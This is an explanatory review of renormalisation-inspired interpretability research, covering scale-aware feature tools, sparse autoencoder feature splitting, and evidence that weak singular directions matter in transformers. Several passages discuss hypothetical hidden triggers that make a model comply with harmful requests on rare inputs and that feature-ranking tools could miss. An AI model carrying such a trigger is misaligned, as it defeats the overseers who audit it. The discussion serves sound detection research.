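If the score worked on models that differ only in their random seed, that would show that it predicts what one architecture learns from one dataset. The next step would be to change the training data and then the architecture, one at a time, keeping the scoring rule fixed. If the score stopped working when the data changed, it would probably be measuring a property of the original dataset.

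## Proposed interpretability tools and the features they could miss

An RG score for features would be most useful as part of a general tool for analysing trained networks. Greenspan and colleagues, who are physicists and AI safety researchers, have published a plan for building one. They named their approach scale-aware interpretability in February 2026. It grew out of a March 2025 roadmap from PIBBSS, a research organisation that brings ideas from other sciences to AI safety. They want the tool to describe a network at a chosen level of detail and give an upper limit on how much the omitted detail could matter.

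### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

The plan distinguishes implicit coarse-graining, which a network does by itself during training or while processing an input, from explicit coarse-graining, which an analyst does to the network afterwards.

The plan's clearest implicit example is the diffusion model, a type of network that many image generators use. Training adds noise to pictures in steps and teaches the network to undo each step. A little noise hides textures and edges, while a lot leaves only the broad composition, so the noise level orders features from fine to coarse. Language models have no such built-in scale. They track topic and speaker over long stretches of text and grammar over short ones. Greenspan and colleagues point out that this order need not match other candidates, such as the strength of a kernel's eigenmodes.

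Explicit methods include clustering neurons, keeping only the strongest modes of a kernel, and training SAEs. Each has a setting for resolution, such as the number of clusters or the size of the dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues argue that this setting should match the finest distinctions the network has learned, because anything finer may be an artefact of the tool. Analysts therefore need to know the network's own scale first, and Greenspan and colleagues expect them to find it largely by experiment.

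### What the tool would take in and return

The tool would need three inputs:

- a set of features, such as directions in activation space or eigenmodes of a kernel
- an order from fine to coarse, with a cutoff
- one or more behaviours to preserve, each with an error budget

For example, the behaviour might be the probability that a model refuses a harmful request, with a budget of one percentage point. The tool would return a shorter list of features, ranked by how much they contribute to the behaviour, and a bound on how much the discarded features could affect it.

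The bound is what Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. Write c for the features that the tool keeps, f for those that it discards, and X(c, f) for the behaviour. The scales are separate if changing f, within some range, never changes X by more than a small amount ε:

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε.

The same feature can be negligible for one behaviour and decisive for another. Suppose that X = c + 0.01f, where f always lies between −1 and 1. Replacing f with zero changes X by at most 0.01. But if the behaviour is a yes-or-no decision based on whether X is positive, f can determine the decision whenever c is between −0.01 and 0.01.

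A bound on the average change would be much weaker. For example, a discarded feature might be active on one input in a million and make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This would change the average refusal rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, far inside the budget. Greenspan and colleagues would prefer a strict bound on every discarded component but consider a probabilistic one more achievable. A probabilistic bound could still allow this feature to be discarded, depending on how it treats rare inputs.

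In physics, such bounds usually rest on locality. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find something that can replace locality in neural networks, starting with toy models and restricted conditions. They do not expect universality or criticality to hold in neural networks in general. Networks and their data have so many dimensions that even a coarse description may need many features. Their plan can succeed without universality, since a bound for one model would be useful even if no other model shared its features.

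### A toy model and a general tool

Greenspan and colleagues model their plan on the recent history of SAEs. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used very small networks to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Within about a year, SAEs had become a mainstream tool for separating such features in language models. Greenspan and colleagues want to repeat this sequence with a toy model of renormalisation and a general renormalisation tool.

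The toy model would show how features combine and coarsen in a network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Knowing the hierarchy would let a researcher check the coarse-graining against the right answer, which is impossible for ordinary text. One candidate is the random hierarchy model, which works like a simple grammar in which randomly chosen rules expand each symbol into a fixed number of lower-level symbols. With two symbols per expansion and three levels, one hidden symbol at the top produces eight visible ones. A good coarse-graining of a network trained on such strings should recover the four hidden symbols above the visible ones, then the two above those, then the one at the top.

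The general tool would do what SAEs now do for real models, but with an adjustable scale and a bound on what it leaves out. The February 2026 plan left both products to future work. It lists separate pieces of recent progress, including the kernel theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, Aryeh Brill's code for generating hierarchical data, and a proposed scale based on how a model divides text into tokens.

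Jennifer Lin, a co-author of the plan, proposed in 2025 to identify features using the empirical neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, this kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters. It is large if a small training step on one input would also change the output on the other. The kernel's eigenmodes are candidate features, and dropping those with small eigenvalues gives a coarser approximation to the network. The kernel theory fixed its modes before training, but Lin's kernel can be computed from the trained network, so its modes can reflect what the network has learned. The cutoff still assumes that modes with small eigenvalues matter little.

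### How a "scientist" feature splits

SAEs have a resolution setting, the number of features in the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers call this feature splitting. Greenspan and colleagues compare it to following an RG flow from coarse to fine, where things that looked identical become distinct at higher resolution. Conversely, replacing the three features with one keeps what the scientists have in common and drops what distinguishes them, much as a block spin does with the spins it replaces.

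An RG step, however, computes the coarse description from the fine one. An analyst who wants a smaller dictionary normally trains a new SAE from scratch, so its features need not be merged versions of those in the larger dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. To test how the dictionaries were related, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If larger dictionaries only split existing features, each inserted feature would duplicate information the smaller SAE already had and make its reconstruction worse. Inserted features that closely resembled an existing one usually did make the reconstruction worse, but those without a close match tended to improve it.

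Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than at other times, compared with 13% higher for the SAE that contained the feature. Such features seem to be largely missing from the smallest SAE, rather than merged with others, which would have left a blurred version of them.

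Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of splitting them. Suppose each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE could use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, with one active at a time. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours the second solution. "Blue square" then has two parents, "blue" and "square", whereas in Kadanoff's scheme each spin belongs to just one block.

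To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of an ordinary one. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split the Einstein feature into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

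Leask and colleagues define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, and conclude that SAEs do not find them. Small dictionaries are incomplete, and many features in large ones are not atomic. SAEs trained with different seeds also do not find the same set of features, so the features are not unique. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Their experiments covered only two language models, and the meta-SAE left 45% of the variation between feature directions unexplained, so it broke the features down only partially.

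Greenspan and colleagues cite these results and prioritise relevance over canonical units. This is consistent with the physics, where a block spin is not atomic and many choices of block can lead to the same large-scale behaviour.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address part of the problem. Each one trains several dictionaries of increasing width together, with each smaller dictionary forming part of the next larger one. The narrow dictionaries tend to learn broad features, and the wider ones add finer features. This gives the analyst linked sets of features at different resolutions, which separately trained SAEs don't provide.

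Greenspan and colleagues note that another type, the matching pursuit SAE, finds a similar order. It picks features one at a time, choosing whichever best explains what is left, and broad features tend to come first. They see the agreement as a sign that the order belongs to the network. But it could also come from the shared objective, because both methods favour features that explain a lot of variation early on, and broad features usually do. Neither method puts a limit on how much the discarded features can affect a model's behaviour.

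### Dangerously irrelevant variables

A feature may rank last because its effect is weak or because it is rarely active. A comparison between models may also exclude a feature that only one of them has. In each case, the feature could still determine what the model does.

Physicists know a version of this problem as the dangerously irrelevant variable. Near its critical temperature, the free energy of a magnet is roughly

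t m² + u m⁴,

where m is the magnetisation, t is the distance from the critical temperature (negative below it), and u is a positive coupling. The magnet settles at the value of m that makes this smallest, which below the critical temperature is m = √(−t/2u). In theory, one can study magnets in more than four dimensions, where u is irrelevant. In five dimensions, for example, an RG step that doubles the unit of length halves u. It therefore looks safe to set u to zero. But at t = −0.02, m is 1 if u = 0.01 and 10 if u = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero.

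Ignoring u also gives the wrong critical exponent for the magnetisation. The formula for m shows that the magnetisation vanishes as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature, so the exponent is 0.5, whereas the standard scaling argument without u gives 0.75 in five dimensions.

Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features as one way their approach could fail. Such a feature would shrink under coarse-graining, but its fluctuations would still change large-scale behaviour. They say the approach could also fail by ordering features along the wrong scale, putting the cutoff in the wrong place, or using a notion of relevance that doesn't match the detail a computation needs.

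The risk is greater if a network has many specialised parts. A reader of *Renormalization Redux*, a forum post that preceded the roadmap, raised this kind of objection, asking how a method suited to large numbers of similar particles would make sense of a tiger, which has distinct cells and tissues. One of the post's authors replied by comparing a network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can treat the nearest impurities one by one and average only over the distant ones, and the author hopes to treat a network's circuits the same way. An analyst would first have to know which circuits are "near" the behaviour in question.

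A search for universal features could also miss a feature that makes one model dangerous. Suppose one of five models has learned to behave dangerously when it sees a particular phrase. Keeping only the features that all five share would exclude the feature behind this behaviour from the analysis.

### Small singular values in transformers

There is direct evidence that transformers use some of their weakest components. A weight matrix acts like a set of independent channels. Each channel picks out one direction of the input, multiplies it by a singular value, and writes the result along one direction of the output. Compression methods often delete the channels with the smallest singular values because this changes the matrix least.

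Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined these channels in BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The singular values of a large random matrix fill a predictable range. If one side of the matrix is four times as long as the other, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units. Values outside the range suggest that training has changed the matrix. They found some values above the range, as expected, but several matrices also had values below it. In one BERT matrix, channels at both ends lined up with independent directions of variation in the layer's activations, with overlaps above 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random directions.

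To test whether these channels matter, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths by size. They deleted one tenth at a time from all Pythia matrices of the same type and measured how much worse the model predicted text from books. Deleting the largest values did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle.

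In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the error bars of five seeds, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

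Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and warn that compressing a model after safety training could remove the effects of that training. Their comparison doesn't establish either point, because the network has a chance to repair the damage only when channels are deleted before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning again after the later deletion would show how much of the difference comes from repair. They also measured accuracy on questions, not safety behaviour. The high rank of the smallest tenth of singular values after fine-tuning is the stronger result, since it does not depend on this comparison.

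*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) provides evidence against the first conclusion. It reports that fine-tuning changed singular values by at most 0.005, that the changes were not concentrated among the largest or smallest values, and that restoring the original values barely affected performance. However, restoring a value leaves its channel in place, while Staats and colleagues removed the whole channel. Fine-tuning could redirect the channels with small singular values while barely changing the values themselves.

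### The choice between "cup" and "glass"

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, ran a cleaner test on a language model's unembedding, the last matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. No later layer can compensate for a change there. Xu sorted the matrix's input directions by singular value into 20 equal bands. In 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the part of the activations in the weakest band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

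In all ten models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, changes in the weakest band moved the scores less than the random changes did. Yet the weakest-band changes altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, and increased the loss several times as much.

Xu's example shows how this can happen. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are the only plausible words after "She poured the milk into the", and they are equally likely. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities from 50–50 to 73–27. The same change to the scores of two implausible words barely affects the prediction. A singular value counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so it can be small for a direction that separates only the few plausible ones. In line with this, the weakest band held several times its 5% share of the difference between the two leading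 candidates.

The effect was uneven across documents. The weakest band changed the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. The 10% of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total excess loss. Checking a typical document would therefore reveal little of the damage in the worst cases.

### Choosing the behaviour first

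Greenspan and colleagues respond to the danger by defining relevance in terms of behaviour. The analyst first chooses which behaviours to preserve, and any feature that affects them counts as relevant, however small it is by other measures. On this view, a dangerously irrelevant feature is a sign that the analyst chose the wrong behaviours.

Xu's results support this approach. Xu deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions and compared the loss with that from deleting random directions. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values gave a higher loss than random deletion in every model at every level. Deleting those with the smallest expected effect on the prediction gave a lower loss than random deletion in all ten models at 10% and 20%, and in most at 5%. The two methods differed only in how they ranked the same set of directions.

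The choice of behaviour also helps to explain some disagreements. Xu cites two earlier studies in which removing the weakest directions at the final layer hardly changed the ranking of the top tokens or the accuracy on tasks. Those directions may be irrelevant to accuracy on a given test and still relevant to the predicted probabilities. (The prompts and scoring differed too, and in one model Xu found that the removal did change the top token more often than random changes.)

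A tool that defines relevance by behaviour would pick out any feature that changes a model's behaviour, even if no other model has it. It could also miss features that every model shares, because these may have no effect on the behaviour in question. Such a tool could therefore be good for checking one model without revealing what models have in common.

A tool that estimates relevance from examples can miss rare features even when the analyst has chosen the right behaviour. Xu's ranking, for instance, averages over 512 documents. If a trigger appears in one document in a million, even a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing it, and a feature that responds only to the trigger would usually score zero. Ruling out such a feature would require a bound that covers untested inputs. Greenspan and colleagues describe the form this bound should take but do not derive one for any trained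 network.
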